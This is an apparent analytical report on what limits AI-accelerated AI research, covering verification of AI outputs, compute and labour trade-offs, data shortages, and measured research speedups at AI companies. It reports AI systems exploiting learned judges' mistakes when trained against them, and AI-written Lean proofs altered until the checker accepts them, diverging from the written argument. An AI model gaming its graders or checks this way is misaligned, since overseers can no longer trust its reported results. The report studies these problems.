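People also have to find out how far they can trust the automated reviewer, for example by checking a random sample of the changes it approved. If they check $n$ changes and find no faults, they can be 95 per cent confident that the fault rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that fewer than one approved change in 1,000 has a serious fault would take 3,000 careful reviews. That is 60 working days for the five reviewers in the example, and the company might have replaced the reviewing model by then.

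### From formal proof to self-assessment

In their survey of recursive self-improvement, Chen and colleagues rank the signals an AI system can use to check whether it has improved, and the most reliable signals apply to the fewest tasks.

| Check | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker confirms each step of a theorem | Few questions in AI research have the form of a theorem |
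| Execution | A program runs and passes its tests | Tests can miss errors |
| Learned judge | A model grades a research report | The judge is only as good as its own understanding |
| Self-assessment | A model rates its confidence in its own answer | Models can be confident and wrong |

Chen and colleagues observe that demonstrated improvements follow this order. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems that discover new algorithms, rely on proof or execution. Systems that only criticise their own work have done much worse. In one experiment the survey describes, models from three providers revised their answers for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information per round fell by 55 per cent, as the models mostly reworded what they had. A single outside check in the third round got them making progress again.

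The survey presents the ordering as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. The ordering may partly reflect which projects researchers choose. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) counted 45 self-improving systems, 31 of which measured their progress against something a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. Improvement is also easier to demonstrate where a reliable score exists, and a system that got better at choosing research questions might have no score to prove it.

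Learned judges matter to the loop because they can grade work that has no tests. Chen and colleagues cite a figure of about 80 per cent for agreement between such judges and people. The judges also tend to favour long answers and their own work. If a system trains hard enough to score well with a judge, the real quality of its work first rises and then falls, because the system learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Companies already depend on judges to measure their own progress. Anthropic, for example, reports that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of its most open-ended programming tasks in May 2026, as graded by a Claude judge.

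A small error rate in a check does far more damage when most of the proposals are bad. Suppose a check accepts 95 per cent of the ideas that work and 5 per cent of those that don't. If an expert submits 1,000 ideas and one in five works, the check accepts 190 good ideas and 40 bad ones, so 17 per cent of the accepted changes are worthless. If an agent submits 1,000 ideas and one in fifty works, the check accepts 19 good ideas and 49 bad ones, so 72 per cent of the accepted changes are worthless. To reduce that share to 17 per cent, the check would have to accept only about 0.4 per cent of the agent's bad ideas.

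Agents can therefore make up for poor judgment by trying more ideas only if the checks are very good. In a loop, bad changes that pass the checks become part of the system that proposes and tests the next ones. Liu and colleagues warn that unreliable feedback can make errors accumulate this way from round to round.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

A person who checks an AI system's work can also make it worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were in decisions, such as judging whether a review was fake. Tasks that involved creating something showed gains, although far fewer experiments tested them. When the AI was better than the person, adding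 the person tended to lower performance.

A little arithmetic shows how this happens. Suppose an AI system is right in a fraction $q$ of cases, and a reviewer corrects a fraction $c$ of its mistakes but also overturns a fraction $f$ of its correct answers. The reviewer improves the result only if

$$c\,(1-q) > f\,q$$

A reviewer who improves a system's results can start to make them worse as the system becomes more accurate, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right. A reviewer who corrects half of its mistakes fixes 5 answers, but if the same reviewer wrongly overturns a tenth of its correct answers, that spoils 9, and the total falls to 86. To improve on the system alone, the reviewer has to overturn fewer than 5.6 per cent of the correct answers. Once the system gets 99 of 100 right, the limit drops to about 0.5 per cent.

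Code review can tolerate more wrong decisions than this. If a reviewer rejects a good change, the team loses some time, but if they approve a dangerous one, it might shut down a service. A reviewer who lowers the number of correct decisions may still be worth having if the few errors they catch are the serious ones.

The experiments behind the 2024 result used older systems, many much simpler than today's models. The newer Norwegian colonoscopy trial fits part of that result, since inexperienced doctors did better with AI than they had without it. The trial couldn't compare them with AI alone because a doctor has to carry out the examination.

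Much of the research from 2025 and 2026 uses machines as reviewers, but they can be unreliable too. Chen and colleagues describe a test in which twelve leading models rated 1,099 research proposals taken from submissions to an AI conference. Compared with the conference's reviewers, the models were too optimistic about which proposals were sound, and the test's creators concluded that models should not screen proposals alone. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) points out that a model checking its own solutions may also favour its own way of reasoning, and that training can reinforce this. This is a reason for caution when Claude reviews code that Claude wrote. A review catches fewer errors if the writer and the reviewer tend to miss the same ones, so a company gains more from a test, or from a reviewer it trained differently.

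### Mathematics as the test case

In mathematics, machines can do almost all the checking for correctness. Lean, a programming language for proofs, lets mathematicians or AI systems spell out an argument in such detail that a relatively small program, the kernel, can check every step. This is the best kind of check, and it used to be extremely laborious, but the effort it takes has fallen along with the effort of producing the work. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) estimates that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's models formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean.

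The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that quantum computers can't be exponentially faster than ordinary ones at answering yes-or-no questions about random inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) announced a proof that the company's research system had found with an unreleased Anthropic model, together with a complete version in Lean. Scott Aaronson, who had posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he believed the proof although he hadn't yet understood it. He trusted it because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had gone through the argument.

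Lean certificates have a very good record so far. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, fewer than half of them with Lean code. A sign error led to the retraction of three that had no Lean code. As of late November, Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, knew of no AI result with a Lean certificate that had needed to be retracted.

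People still have to check that the computer has proved the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false. The theorem says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3, but the two-line version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so $a = b = c = 0$ is a solution. An expert would notice this at once. A formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry, is much harder to check because about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what it means.

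A certificate can also cover less than readers assume when they see the words "checked in Lean". According to Xena, around 38 of about 290 OpenAI results with Lean code have code that doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code did. In one case, the paper's main result settles a question open since 1960, but the code proves only a corollary of that result.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) also point out, in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, that when AI translates a written proof into Lean, it can change the argument until the kernel accepts it. They found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem if the formal statement is correct. But someone who studies the written proof to learn why the theorem is true may be studying an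 argument that no computer has checked.

The kernel, the program that checks proofs, can also have flaws, and AI agents are good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's developers have responded by letting users run a proof through several independent checkers. Claude, under close human supervision, has proved one of these checkers consistent. An error would have to get past all of them, which removes much of the risk from flaws in the checking program, but the statement being proved could still be wrong.

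### Whether people need to understand the results

Many mathematicians object that checking correctness misses the purpose of their work. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They warn that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could damage the field, because it takes years of talks, simplification and teaching to make ideas useful to others.

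In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who value understanding as a means of solving problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind adds that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have never fully understood, so they could also build on machine-checked proofs. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, accepts results verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026).

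This is partly a dispute about what mathematics is for, and the speed of the human-machine loop doesn't depend on who is right. Work has to wait for results to be checked, but not necessarily for people to understand them. If agents find a faster way to carry out a step in training, and a proof or a thorough test shows that it gives the same answers, the next model can use it the same day, whether or not people ever work out why it is faster.

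The two backlogs can shrink at very different speeds. One of the new Lean checkers gets through the language's main library of 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds. At that rate, checking the 17.4 million lines that prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, would take about 12 minutes. However, de Moura says the outside checkers still need work before they can handle the largest projects. Aaronson expects mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

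AI can shorten that time as well. Blanc, Docter and two colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's public models while working to understand the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, and wrote a 27-page guide to it, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*. The guide is dated one day after the announcement, though PSI had shared the proof with them in advance. Dana Moshkovitz, by contrast, struggled with a proof from OpenAI. She had spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, she found the proof so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. How fast people understand a machine's results may depend a lot on whether anyone asks the machine to explain them well.

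AI research is harder to check than mathematics because few of its results are theorems. Nobody can prove in Lean that a model gives honest answers or that a training method will still work in a system a hundred times larger. Researchers have to rely on experiments and judges, which can be wrong. Understanding why a method works helps them check it, because they can then predict where it will fail. For example, researchers couldn't tell from the high score of the agents' weak-supervision method that the method wouldn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

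Understanding also matters when something breaks. One Anthropic employee described days "where everything breaks and I don't understand why". If agents can find and repair the fault, the loop loses little time. If they can't, people have to learn how the system works before they can fix it, and every result nobody studied adds to what they have to learn.

People who choose the next problem also need some understanding, but often they only need to know what is true, not why. A research lead can plan around a proven limit without having read the proof. How much people need to understand therefore depends on how good the checks are and how much of the choosing and repairing people still do. Machines could take over both the choosing and the repairing, leaving no technical need for people to understand the results, but a company might still require someone to understand them before it approves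 the next system.

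## Computing power, experiments and data

Even if machines took over the choosing, checking and repairing, a laboratory would still have to run experiments on computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly shape a public product.

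Laboratories need many experiments because researchers usually can't work out on paper whether an idea will help. A new training method may improve a small model but not a large one, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that testing this often takes a lot of computing. The need for experiments will limit the human-machine loop less if better thinking can replace some of them.

### When only labour grows

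Whitfill and Wu combine thinking and experiments in a formula for effective research effort, $F$, which takes the place of labour in Jones's law:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

$K$ is the computing power for experiments, $L$ is research labour from people and machines, and $\gamma$ is the weight of computing. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, now measures how easily labour can replace computing.

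Suppose a laboratory's labour and computing both start at 1 and have equal weight. The laboratory then adds AI researchers but gets no more computing for experiments.

| Research labour | Research effort at σ = 2 | Research effort at σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 30 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 4.5 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.0 |

If labour can easily replace computing, a thousand times as much labour produces 266 times as much research effort, but if it can't, the same increase produces less than five times as much. In the second case, after the thousandfold increase, doubling labour again would add only 3 per cent to research effort, while doubling computing would add 92 per cent.

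The value 0.7 comes from a 2014 study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. According to *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Epoch AI used it as a guide because it knew of no good estimate for AI research. Manufacturing data is weak evidence about AI research, but the table shows how much the results depend on this value.

If $\sigma$ is above 1, AI that does all the research can sustain an acceleration without more chips when $\lambda > \beta$. If $\sigma$ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress keeps accelerating only if $\beta$ is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed staff of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, only labour's share of $\lambda$ counts. With equal weights and $\lambda = 0.6$, that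 share is 0.3, too little to overcome diminishing returns of $\beta = 0.4$.

### What AI companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu inferred $\sigma$ from how companies responded to prices. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. A company that can easily replace labour with computing should have responded by using far more computing per employee:

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

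Here $H$ is the number of employees, $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the price of computing. If wages double relative to the price of computing, computing per employee rises about sixfold at $\sigma = 2.58$ and stays the same at $\sigma = 0$.

Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They took wages from financial statements where they could, and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites. They used rental rates for graphics chips as the price of computing. Their staff numbers include people who do no research.

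Whitfill and Wu first estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58, which means that labour and computing can easily replace each other. However, experiments may have to grow along with a company's largest models. If a laboratory has enough computing for ten full-size experiments, and its research computing triples while its largest training run becomes five times as big, it can then run only six. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-full-size experiments instead of raw computing, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

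The estimates point in opposite directions because raw computing became cheaper relative to wages while full-size experiments became more expensive. Companies moved spending from salaries to computing. If that spending is counted as buying raw computing, they switched to what had become cheaper, as they would if computing could replace labour. If it is counted as buying full-size experiments, they spent a growing share of their budgets on something whose price was rising, which suggests that labour couldn't replace experiments.

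Neither estimate is reliable. The first falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of computing prices. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the key threshold in their theory.

The second estimate stays near or below zero in every check, but it depends on a questionable assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this essentially holds the number of full-size experiments constant and could make the estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's later figures imply that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much computing as its final training runs, though the two sources may define training differently. A ratio that changed over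 time could distort both estimates, but an error that was the same every year would not matter.

Later work has proposed better measurements but has not produced a better estimate. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive and say it is still unclear whether larger training runs require more computing for experiments. Tadepalli leaves a full account of computing to future research. In a reply to critics, Whitfill says $\sigma$ might fall over time, in which case an intelligence explosion could begin and then fizzle out once $\sigma$ dropped below 1.

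### Getting more from the same computers

The best evidence that judgment can replace computing power comes from TasteVal, where Claude Opus 5.5 could match the best human attempts with less than half the computing power. But each run used only one chip, so it is weak evidence about experiments that need thousands.

A laboratory can also use less computing power by running smaller experiments, if their results carry over to large models. Cunningham and colleagues report that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, over many orders of magnitude. Such regular trends help researchers predict what a larger model will do. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a laboratory that can extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of full size can run a thousand times as many. If AI systems kept getting better at extrapolating,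 the number of useful experiments could keep growing without more chips.

A new method may not keep its advantage in larger models, even if existing methods follow a regular trend. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. By these estimates, better algorithms reduced the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the scale of the leading models. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8-fold and 98-fold, so researchers who tested the improvements only in small models would have seen less than a tenth of the gain.

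Many forecasts ignore this difference. They use effective compute, which multiplies training computation $T$ by the gains from better algorithms $A$, so that doubling either has the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case in which capability is

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

If $A$ and $T$ are both 100, doubling $A$ alone leaves $C$ unchanged, while doubling both quadruples it. AI researchers would then soon need larger training runs to benefit from their ideas. Real progress probably depends less strictly on larger runs, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that help more at larger scales.

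More efficient algorithms have nevertheless greatly reduced the computing power needed for experiments of a fixed size. Between 2019 and 2026, they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of about 700. Companies with few chips have a strong reason to look for such savings, and *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites DeepSeek's innovations as an example.

These savings don't automatically allow more full-size experiments. If a company uses a threefold gain in efficiency to build a correspondingly more capable model, experiments near that model's level also become more demanding, so the company can run only as many as before. It can run more only if its largest models grow more slowly than its gains in efficiency and research computing would allow.

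### Waiting for training runs and hardware

Some steps take a long time even with plenty of computing. Among the feedback loops Ord describes, improving pretraining takes months, and replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on chips, would take decades. Designing better chips for existing factories avoids the wait for a new manufacturing method. OpenAI is also working on chip design, and *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) describes hardware designed for the company's own workloads. Friar announced the first performance measurements of its Jalapeño chip in August 2026.

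AI could shorten training runs by making them more efficient. Suppose a company's training run takes 90 days and a new algorithm makes it three times as efficient. The company could train an equally good model in 30 days, which would shorten the time between generations. It could instead spend the full 90 days training a better model, which would make each generation a larger improvement but wouldn't shorten the time between them.

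Chip supply grows quickly but can't suddenly jump to the amount AI researchers could use. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes almost four years. OpenAI, quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI's 2026 'focus' is 'practical adoption'*, says that securing computing power "requires commitments made years in advance". Power supply, money and local opposition may also hold back growth. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

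More capable models can help pay for more computing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue is growing around threefold a year, but outside investors still fund most of the spending. This feedback loop is slower than one that only improves software, because a company has to earn or raise the money and then wait for the hardware.

A company can redirect its existing chips much faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of research computing it used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share can't grow 100-fold again, and it must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it can't exceed 100 per cent. A chip running an agent can't run an experiment at the same time, so once a company has no spare chips, it can get more AI labour only by running fewer experiments or making its agents use less computing power.

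### Skills that no program can score

Much recent progress in AI came from reinforcement learning in which a program scores the model's attempts. Ord warns that performance may level off on skills that no program can score, even with unlimited computing power. Where automatic scoring is possible, AI can produce its own training data. For example, it can write many mathematics problems and keep those with answers that pass a check.

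Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* presents the case that a lack of data will slow AI research itself. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, points to skills such as research taste, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. Reed suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, an AI company would need months of recordings before it could start using them, and its first attempt would fail.

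Producing this data can also take scarce experts. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for AI companies. Some of these environments teach models to resist hidden malicious instructions. People who are very good at designing such attacks have to help create the tasks, and few are available to hire. McIntyre warns that trying to go too fast produces "slop". A shortage of data can therefore make progress depend again on work done at human speed, even after machines have taken over the programming.

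Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks AI will probably overcome a shortage of data quickly by learning more from less. Humans show that this is possible. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, although that figure leaves out the years already spent learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. Davidson also expects companies to pay for whatever data they need. They already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and, by some guesses, use around 20 per cent of their computing to generate data.

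Reed replies that better learning can't extract information from data that doesn't exist. For example, nobody has records of how an AI system should run a company for decades. This objection is strongest for skills whose results take years to appear, such as choosing research programmes, and much weaker for programming.

Researchers also disagree about how much past progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one argument that most algorithmic progress was progress in data, and another that algorithmic progress mostly let models learn more from the same data. If the first is right, data is more likely to become a bottleneck, unless AI agents can produce good data themselves. Cunningham and colleagues think this is possible for the later stages of training, where AI systems could help design new practice environments.

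### How to tell which limit binds

The most important limit at any moment is the one where a small addition would speed up research the most. Suppose a laboratory's agents can prepare 100 experiments a week, its chips can run 40 and its staff can check 25 results. More agents or chips would not speed up the research. If each check takes 30 minutes, one more hour of review a week would add two results, and an extra researcher would help only by doing some of the checking. Once the staff can check more than 40 results a week, chips become the bottleneck.

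Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. The same survey could ask about twice as many hours for review. The managers' answers would help identify the present bottleneck but would be little help in estimating $\sigma$. In the example with equal weights, doubling labour raises research effort by 46 per cent at $\sigma = 2$ and by 38 per cent at $\sigma = 0.7$, a difference too small for managers to judge. Asking about a tenfold increase would be more informative, because research effort would rise to 4.3 times its original level at $\sigma = 2$ but only 2.4 times at $\sigma = 0.7$. Giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing would be a better test but more expensive. Using AI labour in place of human labour could reduce the cost.

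Spending gives a rougher estimate of how much each input matters. If a company divides its budget well, increasing an input by 1 per cent raises research effort by 1 per cent multiplied by that input's share of spending. Whitfill cites a press report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing in 2024. Leaving other costs aside, 10 per cent more staff would have added about 4 per cent to research effort, and 10 per cent more computing about 6 per cent. Neither input was an overwhelming bottleneck by this measure, but the measure reflects only what the company believed each was worth.

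The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In September, OpenAI called computing "another gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Experiments per active experimenter had reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, interprets charts OpenAI published in November as showing that researchers' use of agents had risen by about 900 per cent since July, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

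A shortage of chips or of people to plan experiments and read the results would explain that pattern. Researchers might also be running larger experiments, or using agents for other work. OpenAI's researchers quickly found other uses for most of the computing power that security restrictions freed up in August, which is some evidence that chips were scarce.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that a lack of computing power hasn't stopped research from speeding up. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration. This doesn't rule out a shortage of computing power for experiments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the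 reasoning.

Companies could get a clearer answer by recording how long each experiment waits for chips and how long each finished result waits for a person to review it. Long waits for chips while reviewers have time to spare would suggest that computing is the bottleneck. If chips were idle while results waited for review, more computing would only add to the unread results.

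## How much research at AI companies has sped up

Most of the figures that AI companies publish measure how much work gets done, rather than the waiting times that would show what holds research back. By late 2026, these figures ranged from the amount of code engineers write to the rate at which new models improve. The increases are smaller for measures closer to actual progress. At Anthropic, code per engineer grew eightfold, while the company's models probably improved about twice as fast as before.

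### More code and more agents

From 2021 to 2024, the amount of code an Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed about the same. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of only suggesting it. It reached 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, according to figures that METR researcher Kwa (2026) analysed. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged.

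OpenAI tracks how long its agents work. Until June 2026, the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its staff worked. By mid-August, OpenAI was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an average of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day for October. Over the same two months, the median researcher's daily use of agents rose from about $600 to $2,400 at list prices.

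More activity doesn't necessarily mean more research. An agent that takes six hours to do a job adds more to the total than one that finishes it in an hour, and an agent making no progress counts as much as one that is making progress. People also use labour for less valuable work when it is easier to get. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that researchers left some experiments undone when testing an idea took a day or two of programming, and that they try far more ideas with AI. If they mainly skipped the less promising experiments before, the extra ones are worth less on average than the old ones.

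### How often agents succeed

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents were completing more of their assigned research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share completed without help rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the rise may have come from researchers learning what to delegate.

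A success rate of 46 per cent saves much less than 46 per cent of the work. Suppose a researcher delegates to AI 100 tasks that would each take the researcher three hours, spends half an hour explaining and checking each one, and redoes every failure from scratch. At a success rate of 23 per cent, the researcher spends 281 hours on the tasks instead of 300. At 46 per cent, the researcher spends 212 hours and finishes 1.4 times as fast as without delegating.

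The real saving is probably larger, because people can step in when an attempt is failing. In OpenAI's September figures, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed such help. Counting only unaided successes therefore leaves out useful work that agents do with some help, though the total doesn't show how much help they needed. The figures also excluded tasks whose outcome OpenAI couldn't establish, and these may well include the most open-ended ones.

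AI agents' success varies a great deal with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running finished models. An average of the two rates would be a poor guide to the speed of a project that needs both. By Amdahl's law, once writing code takes up most of the project's time, help with monitoring speeds the project up less than help with writing code would.

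Claude models have become much better at one narrow task, speeding up a program that trains a small AI model. Anthropic asks each new model to make the program faster without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But people chose the program and the goal, and Anthropic's large training runs didn't become 52 times as fast.

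An agent can also complete a task without contributing an idea that matters. Researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about agents' poor research judgment and "AI slop". They discussed a sample of the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra and credited those ideas to people. For the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights about pretraining. The Rundown AI reports that one researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

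### How much more researchers get done

Uplift measures how much AI's help with all these tasks speeds up a researcher's work as a whole. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines it strictly. An uplift of four means that a company gains as much from AI as it would if its technical staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI.

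In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, and Redwood Research considered a fourfold uplift very unlikely. By October, Anthropic staff who voted with emoji in informal polls estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

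People may give very different answers depending on what a survey asks. In a survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median estimates for the change in the *value* of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. For example, someone who uses AI to make an elaborate project diagram in an hour instead of three working days has worked 24 times as fast, but the diagram wasn't worth three days of work. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

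OpenAI instead asked 101 people about a hypothetical trade. The median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. If that was the most they would have given up, they thought 60 people with agents could do about as much as 100 without, an uplift of 1.7, which is far below 12. However, nobody had to carry out the trade, and people may value colleagues for reasons other than their output over three months.

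METR's first experiment gave good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI speeds them up. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took about 20 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards they thought it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Because the experiment tested the tools of early 2025, it doesn't show how much the agents of late 2026 help. But the developers' misjudgement is still a reason to be cautious about every survey since, because surveys rely on the same kind of impressions.

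METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but it no longer trusts the results. Becker, Rush and colleagues explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those who benefit most stay away, the trial underestimates the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably measure how long developers spent on a task while running several agents.

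Companies could randomly assign teams either the newest model or the previous one, so nobody would have to give up AI. The comparison would measure how much uplift each new model adds, but not the total uplift compared with having no AI.

### Working back from the amount of code

Kwa tried to infer the uplift from the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic. Suppose researchers used to spend a share $c$ of their time on code, and their code output then rises by a factor of $M$ while AI gives them no help with anything else. If the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1, the uplift is

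$$U = M^{c}$$

With half of the time on code, this gives $8^{0.5}$, or 2.83. The estimate hardly changes if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup at coding itself | Share of time now spent on code | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers who can code faster spend more of their time on the other work. To still produce eight times as much code, they must have become extremely fast at coding, and the hours they saved add to their output. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, so a smaller speedup explains the same amount of code.

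The calculation is also some evidence against the strictest use of Amdahl's law. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and half the work was code, researchers would have no reason to write more than twice as much code as before. They wrote eight times as much, so either the proportions can change or much of the new code has little value.

Kwa takes seriously the possibility that AI-written code is longer for the same purpose. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a wide margin of error. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.8 gives 4.4, and if AI also helps less with the most important code, the uplift falls to about 2. Researchers may also write tools they barely need, or write code because it has become fun. But if AI sped up the rest of their work by 30 per cent, the original estimate would rise to 3.2. Kwa's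 central estimate was 2.5 for mid-2026, and others at METR disagreed with it.

Research speeds up by less than the uplift because faster researchers still share the same computers. Kwa used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that raises the uplift to the power of 0.55 and gives computing power the remaining weight of 0.45. Under this formula, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research 1.77 times, and doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of about 3.5. This may explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of producing a sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress, even though its staff reported a fourfold gain.

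### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

The most direct evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. A team the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing, staff and the use of AI. They also saw test scores for unreleased models but didn't try those models. METR took no payment, but it used free tokens from Anthropic, and one team member had declined a job offer from the company.

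Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

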